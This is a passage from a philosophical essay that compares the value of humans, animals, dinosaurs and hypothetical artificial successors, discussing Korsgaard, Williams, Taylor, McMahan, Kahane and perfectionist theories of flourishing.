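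Korsgaard shows why in *Fellow Creatures* by comparing your life with a rabbit's, in a passage Thomas Nagel quotes in his 2019 review for The New York Review of Books. The rabbit's life may matter less to her than yours does to you, but it holds everything of value to her, except perhaps her young. When she dies, all value ends for her, as it does for you when you die. Korsgaard concludes that there is "something imponderable about these comparisons."

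Her explanation still brings back one kind of comparison across species. If we say that death is less bad for a rabbit than for a human, we are comparing how much each creature loses. Korsgaard accepts comparisons of this general kind. She says her argument is against adding up what is good for different creatures, not against comparing the sizes of those goods. In her example, saving Adam's life does more for him than a piece of chocolate does for Bella, which gives him a stronger claim to our help. But Adam and Bella are both human, and she assumes that the same things are good for both of them. We can't simply assume that about a human and a rabbit, so we would need some way to measure what each has to lose.

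The comparison could also favour a successor over a human. Suppose a successor had feelings, remembered everything and kept up its friendships and projects for a thousand years. Its self might be more unified than Maria's, and then by the same reasoning it would have more to lose by dying. That would be a reason to save the successor first, but it wouldn't make the successor more important than Maria, or its world better than hers.

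Newborn babies raise a difficulty, because a baby's point of view has had little time to become unified. In *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022), Korsgaard answers a related argument by saying that an infant is a being at one stage of its life, not a kind of being. In her view, moral standing belongs to the subject of the whole life. If we also judge what a baby loses by its whole life, its death can be as great a loss as an adult's. Sebo thinks that an infant has moral standing as an infant, in addition to the standing of the subject of the whole life.

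### Can we do without totals?

Suppose we can save either one person or five others. Most people think we should save the five. The philosopher John Taurek suggested tossing a coin, which gives each of the six an equal chance. Korsgaard defends him on the grounds that we may owe it to each of the six to save them if we can, but we don't owe it to anyone to save as many as possible. She says that choosing the five because there are more of them treats each life as replaceable by another.

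Many readers will take this as a reason to reject Korsgaard's view. Her view also conflicts with the common belief that a pain is bad whoever feels it and that two such pains are worse than one. As Nagel explains, utilitarians think that pain is bad absolutely, not just for the one who feels it, so every creature's pain counts towards a single total. Korsgaard can agree that everyone has reason to care about a stranger's pain, but she denies that two people's pains add up to a larger pain that is bad for somebody.

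Sebo argues that Korsgaard could accept tethered value and still add up value across creatures. Each creature's pleasure is good for that creature, and the total could be good because of the pleasures that make it up, without being good for anyone in particular. Korsgaard would say that this separates the good from the creatures who have it.

The disagreement comes from two readings of Korsgaard's premise. On the stronger reading, everything good must itself be good for someone, so a total summed across different lives can't count as good. On the weaker reading, everything good must only depend on what is good for someone. The weaker reading is enough to reject Moore's claim that an empty world can be good, and the carrot argument supports it just as well as the stronger one. On that reading, though, we can still say that a hundred billion contented successors are better than a billion slightly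 happier humans. Korsgaard therefore needs the stronger reading, and her best support for it is the moral argument that adding lives together disrespects the individuals who live them.

Sebo also points out that we can't avoid choosing between creatures. Korsgaard advises us to avoid conflicts of duty where we can, and to accept that sometimes we can't do everything we should. But humans already influence which wild animals will exist and how they will live, and what helps a lion harms an antelope. Sebo thinks Korsgaard's approach may offer no way to resolve such conflicts. Her more recent idea that we should help whoever has the strongest claim is a partial answer. It implies that we should save one life rather than give chocolate to thousands of people, but when the claims are equally strong, we are left to flip a coin, as Taurek proposed.

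Someone might instead favour humans without claiming that they are better. Nagel describes this as partiality out of solidarity with our own kind, like the special concern people have for their families. Korsgaard considers whether it could justify putting humans first in a life-or-death emergency, such as rats spreading plague. Nagel thinks this falls far short of justifying the routine killing of animals for food. Partiality also gives each kind a reason to favour its own members, so it can't show that one kind is better than another.

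## Is there a standpoint outside every species?

In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argues that people may favour humans simply for being human. He thinks they can do this out of solidarity, without taking a view on whether humans are better than other animals.

Williams starts from the belief, shared by Renaissance writers who disagreed about human nature, that humans have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Petrarch and his successors celebrated human dignity. Martin Luther thought humans wretched and fallen, but believed their fall was of supreme concern to God. Fewer people now believe that humans have this importance, yet many feel that the size of the universe makes human life trivial. Williams calls this a muddle because it treats humans as having failed a test of cosmic significance when there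 is no such test for them to fail. If there is no cosmic point of view, human activities can matter or fail to matter only from some actual point of view, and they matter a great deal from ours.

When we hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without asking what they are like. Williams thinks this shows only that humans are more important to us, not that they are more important, period. Critics reply that a preference without a reason is a prejudice, and they call this one *speciesism* to compare it to racism and sexism.

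Williams agrees that humans are spectacular in their language, culture and technology, but he can't see how this justifies eating other animals or poisoning insects, unless it is simply better that culture should flourish than that other species should go on doing the amazing things they do. Even if it could be simply better for one sort of animal to flourish, it isn't clear why it should be ours, since insects, for example, have diversified astonishingly. His main objection is that we can't make sense of "simply better". In the terms used earlier, "simply" removes the point of view that the comparison needs in order to have a meaning.

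Williams poses the same challenge to Peter Singer, who thinks killing a person is more serious than killing most animals because persons are rational and self-aware. Williams asks why those properties should count if being human doesn't. If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value that. If we say instead that the world is simply better for containing rational beings, Williams thinks we are imagining that our own properties are being "cheered on by the universe."

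This puts Singer's properties on the same footing as humanity, but it doesn't show that the same is true of every property. Suffering seems to be an exception, because it matters to the one who suffers regardless of what anyone else values. Singer, a utilitarian, would explain the special importance of persons partly by the special ways they can suffer.

### The impartial observer

Many utilitarians imagine an ideal observer who knows everything and favours nobody. Such an observer might seem able to rank a world of humans against a world of dinosaurs without relying on any value built into the universe.

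Williams asks what it would be like to feel every creature's suffering as vividly as your own. He calls it "an ultimate horror, an unendurable nightmare", and thinks that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer and the Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that such an observer would feel happiness too, and would destroy the planet only if the suffering outweighed it. Grau defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016). He doubts that any amount of pleasure would console a being in such torment, and compares the case to the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child.

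This shows more about what a mind could bear than about which world is better. A doctor in a crowded emergency room can judge which of forty patients is worst off without feeling their pain, and feeling it would probably impair her judgment. The observer might be equally calm, but would still have to know how a Triceratops's pleasure in grazing compares with Maria's pleasure in a proof. Being impartial between them isn't enough to work out how large either pleasure is.

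### Would the same reasoning excuse racism?

Savulescu argues that if "she's one of us" is a good enough reason when "us" means humans, a racist could say the same about his race. Williams had already tried to answer this charge of prejudice. He says racists have seldom treated skin colour as a sufficient reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of the people they oppressed. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support. Williams adds that other animals can't ask us for a justification, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A man who thinks this is the only question about another group of people is already prejudiced.

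Savulescu calls these differences accidental, since racists could have appealed to race alone, and people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams is describing attitudes people really have, and that a contingent attitude can still go deep. That is true, but the worry remains, and Williams himself concedes that the difference in structure doesn't rule out that favouring humans is a prejudice. We can imagine a racist who believes nothing false about other races and just cares more about his own. Part of what is wrong with his attitude is that he can't justify it to the people it harms. If that is the main difference from favouring humans, the defence works only as long as nobody outside our species can ask for a justification.

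Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary, because it depends only on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of all humans are made of silicon rather than carbon. We probably wouldn't be much bothered, so he concludes that species can't be what matters to us.

Grau agrees about the reaction but not the conclusion. He thinks the "human being" of moral thought is an everyday idea of the kind of creature we are, which is older than biology and would include our silicon neighbours. Grau notes that Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, likewise denies that Williams had a simple biological concept in mind. But if silicon people who live as we do count as human, we can't appeal to loyalty to humans to exclude an artificial successor merely because of what it is made of. We would have to ask how much of our way of life it shared.

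Savulescu thinks our behaviour shows that we really value the characteristics of persons, since doctors sometimes withdraw feeding tubes from patients in a persistent vegetative state. Grau replies with Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no rationality or feeling, yet it matters to us that it is human. Diamond (2018), in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice*, argues that critics have misunderstood Williams's essay, and connects it with his wider criticism of moral theories. If she is right, Williams doubts that we need a list of properties that make a being more valuable, so we shouldn't read him as adding "human" to one.

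### Which side are you on?

Williams then imagines aliens who could ask us for a justification. They are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to an ethnic group that resists assimilation. He thinks the story shows that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have but seldom need to spell out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in the same way.

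We might share some moral principles with the aliens, but Williams points out that this wouldn't automatically favour the collaborators. The best arrangement might be a non-aggression pact in which each side keeps to itself. But if the two sides had to live together, the shared principles might require us to give up our prejudices.

In the last version of the story, the aliens study our history and conclude that we can't be reformed, and that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes us. Williams argues that people who reject every appeal to species might have to agree, though he doesn't say that wise aliens would think this. If these people felt reluctant to agree, they couldn't rule out that their reluctance was one more self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

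Singer answers, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing humanity, but says that if there were none, we should reject the instinct to side with our own species. Savulescu thinks we could still be justified in resisting, because self-interest gives people reasons that compete with moral ones, as when a soldier has most reason to desert although it is his duty to stay. Grau objects that this defence sets morality aside, whereas Williams wanted to know whether an impartial moralist could defend the resisters on moral grounds.

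Singer's answer assumes that one side can be right from a standpoint that belongs to neither. Williams denies this, so they are unlikely to persuade each other. Much of the example's force comes from the killing it involves. We can oppose the aliens because billions of people want to go on living, and this reason would count equally against killing billions of aliens.

Suppose instead that humans were dying out anyway, and someone could choose whether new humans or the aliens would live on Earth afterwards. A human might choose humans out of loyalty, without thinking them better, and an alien might choose aliens for the same reason. If Williams is right, neither would be making a mistake.

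### Importance depends on what else there is

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, Kahane (2013) thinks that philosophers like Williams dismiss cosmic significance too quickly. He separates two questions that Williams treats as one: where value comes from, and how much of the world we consider when we judge what is important. For Kahane, the cosmic standpoint is a view of everything, and it doesn't belong to the cosmos or to anyone else. On this view, how cosmically significant something is depends on how much attention it deserves when we take everything into account.

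We can ask this even if all value comes from human attitudes. Kahane mentions the agony of a dying prehistoric mammal. Someone who thinks all value comes from human attitudes can still call that agony bad, although nobody held those attitudes until millions of years later. Williams says that there is no point of view except ours. Even if he is right about the source of value, it doesn't follow that our judgments apply only to ourselves.

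Kahane also questions Williams's comforting assumption that, even if nothing is objectively valuable, things can still be valuable because they are valuable to us. That depends on what "valuable" means. J. L. Mackie thought that to call something valuable is to claim that it is objectively valuable. If he is right and there is no objective value, then nothing has value, however much we care about it. Kahane adds that the size of the universe is irrelevant, because if science rules out objective value, it would do so even in a tiny universe.

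Size seems to matter because significance differs from value. A person's pain is just as bad in a ward full of other sufferers as it is when she is alone, but in the ward it deserves a smaller share of the attention. Humanity's significance therefore depends on what else in the universe has value. If there is no life beyond Earth, humans and other sentient animals may be the only things that matter anywhere, but if the galaxies are full of minds, we are much less significant. Nobody knows which is true, and the fact that the universe has no point of view doesn't settle the question.

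This reasoning mostly compares living things with empty space, rock and gas. To show that humans are especially significant, Kahane needs a further premise, that intelligence brings a distinctive and superior kind of value. He says this premise is very widely accepted. But everyone who has been asked is human, and Williams would say that such agreement is just what we should expect from human prejudice. Paul Taylor makes a related complaint about judging other species by human merits.

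To take Kahane's standpoint, we must also be able to compare the overall value of different things. He admits that such comparisons are hard and often imprecise, but sees no great conceptual difficulty in them. Geach and Korsgaard think there is one when the things are different kinds of creature. Taking a wider view can't remove this difficulty, because we can't rank humans and dinosaurs from any standpoint unless we can compare their value. People who welcome an AI successor on behalf of the universe must likewise be able to compare its value with ours.

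Kahane allows that creatures "as good, or much better" might have evolved in our place. He thinks that if we are alone in the universe, it matters greatly that beings like us exist, but much less that they are human. Williams could accept "much better" only as a judgment by standards that someone actually holds.

Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, thinks that both philosophers misdiagnose our feeling of insignificance. He suggests that we feel insignificant because we have so little causal influence over the universe. In this sense, a mass of warm, moist air can be significant in producing a hurricane even if the hurricane harms nobody. Hughes still feels insignificant when he imagines that we are alone in the universe. "Humans are more important than dinosaurs" could also be about influence, since humans have changed the planet in ways no dinosaur did. But influence alone wouldn't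 make humans better, since the asteroid that struck at the end of the dinosaurs' reign also had an enormous influence and nobody thinks it was better than the dinosaurs.

### Values that change with the species

The philosopher Nicholas Agar holds a view he calls *species-relativism*, that experiences and ways of living that one species properly values may have no value for another. He uses it to argue against radical enhancement, which *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), his summary of his book *Humanity's End*, defines as raising human attributes and abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible.

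Danaher (2011), in *The Species-Relativist Argument*, reconstructs Agar's case against radical enhancement. It holds that humans should promote or honour what they value. Radical enhancement may create beings who are no longer human, and their experiences and ways of living may lack value for humans, so we should not pursue it. Because this loss of value is only a possibility, Agar adds a precautionary principle: if a policy might lead to a particularly bad outcome, we should reject it unless its defenders can show that the outcome won't occur. Danaher notes that this principle gives little guidance until someone specifies which outcomes are bad enough to count and how strong the evidence for them must be.

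Suppose Maria could have an enhancement that would let her see the proof of any theorem at a glance. She loves working on a problem for months and would lose that, so by her present values the enhanced life is worse in an important respect. But after the change she might think of her months of struggle as we think of learning to tie our shoes, and she would have as good a reason to refuse to change back. Species-relativism allows both judgments to be right. It can give Maria a reason to stay as she is, but it can't show that the enhanced life is worse except by human standards.

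Danaher compares this with cultural relativism, which raises the question of why we shouldn't adopt another perspective. Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures. He also accepts that species can share some values, and pain may be bad for all of them. This limits the relativism, because if the enhancement also cured Maria's chronic pain, she could agree with her later self that this part of her life had improved. It is also unclear why species should be the boundary that matters, since two humans, such as a monk and a racing driver, may each see little value in how the other lives.

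Savulescu comes close to the opposite view. According to Grau, he wavers but sometimes seems to hold that moral status rises by degrees with the capacities that make someone a person. He accepts that on this view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live". He also makes a separate claim, about welfare, that we might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line.

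Agar and Savulescu could agree about everything an enhanced being can do and feel, but still disagree about whether the standard for a good human life applies to it and whether more intelligence makes its life better. Learning more about the being wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it depends partly on a question in metaethics: what makes value judgments true.

### Darwin's hive-bees

Charles Darwin described a more extreme clash of values in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that any social animal would develop a conscience if it became as intelligent as a human, but that its conscience needn't resemble ours. In a beehive, normally only the queen breeds. The workers, which are also female, get rid of their brothers, the drones, when the hive no longer needs them. A queen may kill rival queens, including her own daughters. Darwin wrote that if humans grew up under exactly the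 same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution to the population question. In a later edition Darwin doubted this, because some human societies had practised infanticide. Sidgwick assumed that better thinking would bring the bees' values closer to ours, but Darwin's example suggests that it might only make them better at living by the values they already have.

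In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street uses this kind of contingency to argue against *realism*, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. If that influence had nothing to do with what is really valuable, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to be right. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. She also rejects the possible realist reply that our ancestors survived because they could detect what is really valuable. She thinks there is a simpler explanation, which is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is good independently of what anyone thinks.

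### When both kinds have thought it through

Suppose Darwin's bees and humans know all the relevant facts and have made their values fully consistent. The bees still judge a world where sisters kill their brothers for the hive to be better than one where they don't, and the humans judge it to be worse.

If realism is true, the bees and the humans contradict each other, and at least one side is mistaken. Both are mistaken if neither world is better. Careful reflection doesn't guarantee the truth, because both sides may have started from false values. The question has meaning and may well have an answer, but if Street is right about evolution, neither side has much reason to trust its own answer. In that case the comparison fails because of ignorance, the third kind of failure described earlier.

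Realists can reply that reason corrects the moral attitudes evolution gave us. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that natural selection explains why we favour our relatives, but is unlikely to have favoured the principle that a stranger's good matters as much as our own. If, as they think, we know this principle through reason, clever bees could discover it too. The principle might not rule out killing drones, but it would require the bees to take the drones' loss into account, and the argument would then be about how large that loss is.

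*Relativists* hold that "better" is incomplete until we say by whose standards. On this view, the bees' world is better by the bees' standards and worse by the humans', and both judgments are true, just as a person in Sydney who says in July that it is winter doesn't contradict a person in London who says it is summer. There are facts about what each standard implies, but no fact about which world is better independently of any standard. The relativist still has to say whose standards count. Agar chooses the species, but someone else might choose a culture or an individual.

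Kahane warns against confusing relativism with the view that value comes from our attitudes. On the second view, humans can condemn the killing of drones in any hive in the universe, whatever the bees think. Humans and bees may each judge the whole universe without contradicting each other. If human attitudes fix what our word "better" means, bee attitudes may fix what the bees' word means, and the two species would then be applying different standards.

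*Constructivists* think that what a being should value is whatever follows from its own practical point of view, once it has thought everything through. In Street's version, this depends on the values the being starts with. On this view, a perfectly consistent bee can approve of the killing and a human can be horrified by it without either being mistaken.

Williams's view of reasons leads to a similar conclusion. As Grau explains it, you have a reason to do something only if you could reach it by sound deliberation from the loyalties, projects and feelings you already have. Savulescu objects that a parent who didn't care about his child would then have no reason to care. Grau answers that deliberation can change what we care about, so such a parent might well have a reason. That reply doesn't help with the bees, because we have supposed they have already deliberated as far as they can.

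Korsgaard's constructivism gives a different result, because she thinks some values follow from making choices at all. Her argument from consistency would apply to bees too, so bees who think a drone's good counts for nothing haven't finished reflecting. But she still wouldn't rank a world of humans against a world of bees, because she thinks value is always tethered to some creature.

Two kinds of being can be in conflict without contradicting each other. If bees and humans want to fill the same valley, they can't both get their way, even if everything each side says is true. The philosopher Charles Stevenson called this a disagreement in attitude. On Street's view, neither side could win by showing that the other had made a mistake, so they would have to bargain, fight or keep apart, as in the pact Williams imagines with the aliens.

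A relativist can agree that humans are better than dinosaurs, meaning better by human standards. Dinosaurs presumably had no standards of their own by which to disagree, but an artificial successor might. It could judge that successors are better than humans, and by its own standards it could be right. Humans who disagreed would be right by human standards, and neither side's judgment would give the other a reason to change its mind.

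## Can standards of flourishing rank one kind above another?

Darwin's bees and humans judge each other by the values they happen to hold. An older tradition instead tries to base the standard on the nature of the being judged. *Perfectionism* is the view that a being's life goes well to the extent that the being develops the capacities that are part of its nature.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looks for the human good by asking what humans characteristically do. A flute player does well by playing the flute well, so if humans have a characteristic activity, they presumably do well by doing it well. He settles on activity guided by reason, because plants also grow and feed, and horses and oxen also perceive. He concludes that the best human life consists in doing this excellently over a whole lifetime.

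Aristotle reaches this answer by ruling out what we share with other living things, so it depends on what else exists. If artificial minds could reason as well as we do, reason would no longer set us apart, and by the same argument we would have to look for the human good elsewhere. But it is hard to believe that mathematics would stop being good for Maria because a machine could do it too.

Thomas Hurka avoids this problem in *Perfectionism* (1993). He defines human nature by the properties essential to humans, which nobody could lack and still be human, even if other beings share them. He counts only properties that depend on being alive, which rules out those we share with rocks, such as taking up space. This leaves a working body and the ability to reason about what to believe and what to do. According to Haji's *Consequentialist Perfectionism* (2010), Hurka's basic moral principle is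 to promote the greatest development of the nature of all humans. The principle doesn't mention other animals.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot follows Geach in thinking that "good" needs a noun, and for living things she takes the noun from the species. An oak should have deep, sturdy roots because of the way oaks live. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is a defective wolf. Foot thinks that a human who breaks promises is defective in the same way, because humans can't live well without trusting each other. Hurka disagrees with this last step because he thinks people can develop their nature to a high degree without acting morally.

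Foot's natural goodness is goodness as a member of a kind, which isn't always good for the individual. A worker honeybee that stings a bear to defend the hive is doing what a good worker does, but it dies as a result. To get a theory of welfare from natural goodness, a perfectionist has to add that developing your nature benefits you.

### A Triceratops at 90 per cent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes human nature perfectionism from objective goods perfectionism. Human nature perfectionists hold that certain things are good for us because they develop our nature. Objective goods perfectionists identify such goods without relating them to human nature. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), the traditional goods include knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult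 goals.

We can extend either type to other animals. If a human life is good because it develops human nature, a Triceratops's life is presumably good because it develops Triceratops nature. We should then measure each being against its own kind (the *own-kind standard*). But if knowledge is good whatever a being's nature is, we can measure every being by the same list of excellences (a *shared list*).

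Suppose a healthy Triceratops reaches 90 per cent of what its kind can achieve, while Maria, held back by her illness, reaches 60 per cent of what humans can achieve. By the own-kind standard, the Triceratops fares better.

Now suppose that the shared list contains only knowledge and rational agency, which is the ability to choose aims for reasons and act on them. Suppose also that the best possible human life scores 100 and the best possible Triceratops life scores 10. Our Triceratops then scores 9 and Maria scores 60, so Maria fares better. The Triceratops would fare better if the best possible life for its kind scored more than about 67, because 90 per cent of that is more than 60. Someone who added strength to the list might be able to argue for such a figure.

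The own-kind standard measures how fully each individual flourishes, not which kind is better. If Maria recovers and reaches 95 per cent, and the Triceratops starves and drops to 30, the order is reversed although neither kind has changed. Taking averages doesn't help. A female cod can lay millions of eggs, and nearly all of her young die early, so the average cod achieves very little of what a cod can. That low average reflects how dangerous the sea is for young cod, and doesn't make cod a worse kind of being than elephants. Similarly, if one student gets 90 per cent in geography and another gets 60 per cent in physics, we can't tell from their marks which subject is more worth studying.

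The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), thinks we need both kinds of measurement. He distinguishes a being's level of well-being from its *fortune*, which is how well it is doing relative to some standard. He thinks a contented dog has a fairly low level of well-being, because it can't have things like creative achievement or the higher forms of knowledge. But it isn't unfortunate if it has a good life for a dog. Likewise, Maria could have more well-being than the Triceratops and still be the unfortunate one.

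McMahan repeats a story about the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who is said to have left his cat asleep in his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat and not a person. Most people would think this pity misplaced, and the own-kind standard explains why: the cat has everything a cat needs.

Višak (2017), in *Cross-Species Comparisons of Welfare*, doesn't accept that the cat is limited to a lower level of well-being. She defends a theory of welfare as self-fulfilment, and concludes that a squirrel faring as well as it can is just as well off as a human faring as well as they can. If she is right, humans don't have better lives than squirrels just because they can do more. But her claim is about how well lives go for those who live them, so it doesn't show that humans and squirrels are equally good kinds of being.

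### The Superchimp

McMahan agrees that a contented dog is fortunate, but he rejects the view that the norm for its species makes it so, which he calls the *Species Norm Account*. The most plausible version of this account compares a being's well-being with the levels that the normal capacities of its species make possible. It doesn't use the species' average, because then we couldn't say that nearly everyone was unfortunate in periods when most human lives were short and brutal. This version fits the common belief that a human born with the mental capacities of a dog is unfortunate, although the dog is not.

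McMahan's main counterexample is a chimpanzee whose genes scientists have altered to give it the mind of a ten-year-old child. This "Superchimp" uses its new abilities for some years, until brain damage reduces it to the mental level of an ordinary chimpanzee. It then lives contentedly among other chimpanzees. According to the Species Norm Account, it is no more unfortunate than they are. McMahan thinks it is clearly more unfortunate, just as a child would be after a similar loss.

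In a sequel, the altered chimpanzees pass on their intelligence and eventually outnumber the ordinary ones. This raises the norm for the species, so the account implies that the ordinary chimpanzees have become unfortunate, although their lives haven't changed. McMahan finds this absurd. A defender might say that the clever chimpanzees are a new species with its own norm. McMahan replies that an equally large inherited loss of intelligence would then also create a new species. Humans with severe inherited cognitive impairments would no longer count as human, so they couldn't count as unfortunate by human standards.

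McMahan also imagines that the philosopher Bertrand Russell has a stroke that leaves him with the well-being of a contented dog. A very dull man has a stroke with the same result, and a third person has been in that state since birth. All three are human and have the same level of well-being, so the Species Norm Account implies that they are equally unfortunate. McMahan thinks that Russell is the most unfortunate because he has lost the most, and that the third person is the least unfortunate.

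McMahan therefore compares each individual with itself. On his view, a being is unfortunate when its well-being falls far short of what it could have had with the highest capacities it ever developed or was born with the potential to develop. This explains the cases of Russell and the Superchimp. It also implies that someone born with severe cognitive impairments need not be unfortunate, which McMahan admits contradicts common sense.

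He also admits that he can't say exactly what counts as potential. If eye transplants were routine, we would say that a person born blind because of defective eyes had the potential to see. But suppose surgeons could also make a dog as intelligent as a human by adding brain tissue. If that counted as the dog's potential, every ordinary dog would be unfortunate, and McTaggart would have been right that his cat was too.

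### Two ways to be deprived

Christopher Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, replies that a being can be deprived relative to its species or relative to its own potential, and that we don't have to choose between the two comparisons. The brain-damaged Superchimp has lost abilities, so it is deprived relative to its own potential, but it isn't deprived relative to chimpanzees. A ten-year-old child with the same injury is deprived in both ways. Grau is inclined to think that the two deprivations add up, which would make the child worse off, other things being equal.

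Grau doesn't find the sequel absurd either. He imagines that humans become far more intelligent, and that a child is then born with what we now consider normal intelligence. He thinks we could reasonably call this child deprived, and that this would seem strange only if we had come to see the cleverer humans as a different kind of being. He adds that McMahan's later book, *The Ethics of Killing*, lets us judge people's fortune partly by comparing them with others of their nation or social class. Grau asks why species shouldn't be relevant if those groups are.

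McMahan suggests an answer in his 1996 article. He imagines waking up to find that everyone else has become much more intelligent overnight. He agrees that he would be unfortunate, partly because he would be left behind, and partly because he identifies with other people and measures himself against them. But he doubts he would feel unfortunate if he lived in a remote colony that the change hadn't reached and heard the news from Earth. Ordinary chimpanzees don't identify with their species, so the arrival of cleverer chimpanzees doesn't make them unfortunate.

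This weakens Grau's reply to the sequel, because it explains why we might pity the human child but not the chimpanzees. It doesn't affect his reply about the original Superchimp, since someone who believes in species norms can agree that the animal is deprived in another way. But anyone who agrees to that has to give up the claim that species alone determines how well a being is doing.

Standards of flourishing don't by themselves make one kind better than another. McMahan does rank kinds, but he treats this as a separate judgment based on their psychological capacities and potential. He thinks it is better to be a higher form of being, but not a misfortune to be a lower one. We don't, for example, consider ourselves unfortunate for not being gods. Such a ranking needs something like a shared list of what makes a being better, which raises the question of who decides what goes on it.

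### The cheetah's speed

In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, the philosopher Paul Taylor (1981) argues that people who rank humans above other species have chosen a list of abilities that favours humans. We can reason and create art, but cheetahs run faster than we do and eagles see better. If having an ability that others lack is a sign of superiority, it isn't obvious why only our abilities should count.

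Taylor thinks that if we judge other species only by human values, such as by ranking reason and creativity above speed, we have already assumed the superiority we are trying to prove. Reason and creativity are valuable to humans because human civilisation depends on them. But a cheetah that ran as slowly as a human couldn't survive, so speed is more important for the cheetah's good. Similarly, a monkey may be worse than a human at mathematics but better at climbing trees.

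He also calls it a confusion to say that humans are morally superior because only they can act morally. Like the Triceratops, other animals aren't subject to moral standards, so they can't fall short of them.

So far Taylor has been discussing *merit*, which is how well something meets a standard. People who call humans superior may instead mean that humans have more *inherent worth*, so that a human's good deserves more concern for its own sake, whatever the human's merits. Taylor compares this with a hereditary aristocracy, in which a nobleman ranked above a peasant because of his birth, even if he was a fool. Modern democracies reject such ranks among humans, but most of their citizens still rank species this way. One of the traditional defences Taylor examines is that only humans have souls. He replies that even if this were true, we would still need to know why a soul makes a being worth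 more.

Taylor also objects to our calling the dinosaurs a failure. He says they existed for 65 million years, though Science Friday's *In Defense Of Dinosaurs* gives 165 million. He quotes Stephen Clark's suggestion that we wait to judge them until we have lasted a tenth as long. This comparison is a little unfair to us, because dinosaurs were a large group of species and we are only one. Triceratops lasted about two million years, which is still several times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. But survival is just another standard of merit, and horseshoe crabs do better by it than dinosaurs or humans.

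The philosopher Susana Monsó agrees that we can measure superiority only by some standard, but thinks we can still rank humans as superior by human standards. She says more neutral standards may give other results. Her view is compatible with much of what Taylor says about merit, as long as nobody treats human standards as the only valid ones.

Defenders of a shared list may also say that only things worth having for their own sake belong on it. They can point out that a cheetah needs speed to catch food, whereas Maria values understanding a proof for its own sake. Taylor replies that thinking is valuable in itself only to humans, who value it that way. The dispute is therefore about whether humans value understanding because it is good or make it good by valuing it. Taylor's examples show that a list of human excellences needs a defence, but they don't rule one out.

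### Schmidtz's reply

In *Are All Species Equal?* (1998), Schmidtz argues that Taylor's examples are misleading. Cheetahs and chimpanzees can both run, so their speeds differ only in degree. But a chimpanzee can feel and a tree can't, and he thinks it is reasonable to see this as a difference in kind. He also denies that valuing intelligence as one ability among others is biased towards humans, since dolphins and apes may have it too. He thinks valuing only what all living things have in common would be just as arbitrary.

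Schmidtz takes a further argument from Anderson's *Species Equality and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (1993). Like plants, pigs can grow and be healthy, but they can also enjoy being healthy. Humans can do all of this and can also think about it. A human is therefore "swine-plus", having everything that a pig has and something more. We can then conclude that the human's capacities are superior without deciding whether thinking is more valuable than feeling.

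This argument works only if one being's capacities include all of the other's. Human capacities seem to include those of other animals if we describe them broadly, as growing, feeling and thinking. But pigs have a much better sense of smell than humans, and a Triceratops had horns and enormous strength. If we count those, a human isn't "Triceratops-plus", and we again have to decide which capacities matter. The argument also assumes that the extra capacity is a good one to have. An animal that differed from a pig only in that it could also feel constant dread wouldn't be better than a pig.

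Schmidtz also finds a gap in Taylor's reasoning. Taylor argues that nobody has shown humans to be superior, and concludes that all living things have equal inherent worth. But humans might be inferior, or they might have a different sort of value that we can't compare with that of other species, which would make them what Chang calls non-comparable in worth. If we can compare them, Schmidtz thinks it would be "quite a fluke" for every species to be exactly equal.

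French (1995), in *Against Biospherical Egalitarianism*, accuses Taylor of relying on rankings himself when the interests of different species conflict. Schmidtz thinks Taylor can answer this. A soldier who kills an enemy to save his own life needn't think the enemy is an inferior form of life, and the same is true of a person who kills a bear in self-defence. But Schmidtz can't accept the apparent implication that it makes no difference what we kill. He agrees with most vegetarians that it is worse to kill a cow than a potato.

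Comparing a cow with a potato gives us a strong reason to reject equality between species, because the cow can feel and the potato can't. But that difference doesn't help us rank humans above a Triceratops, which could also feel. Schmidtz thinks chimpanzees have a higher standing than mice, and that this gives us a reason to experiment on mice instead. He doubts we should spend much time ranking species, though, even as equals, and says that doing so can seem like a child's game.

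### When designers choose the nature

Perfectionists can usually take a creature's nature as given, but the designers of an artificial successor would have to choose its nature. Suppose they build a successor whose only purpose is to keep a warehouse at 20 degrees. It never fails at this job, and it enjoys it. If its purpose is its nature, it reaches 100 per cent of what its kind can achieve. By the own-kind standard, it fares better than the Triceratops at 90 per cent and much better than Maria at 60.

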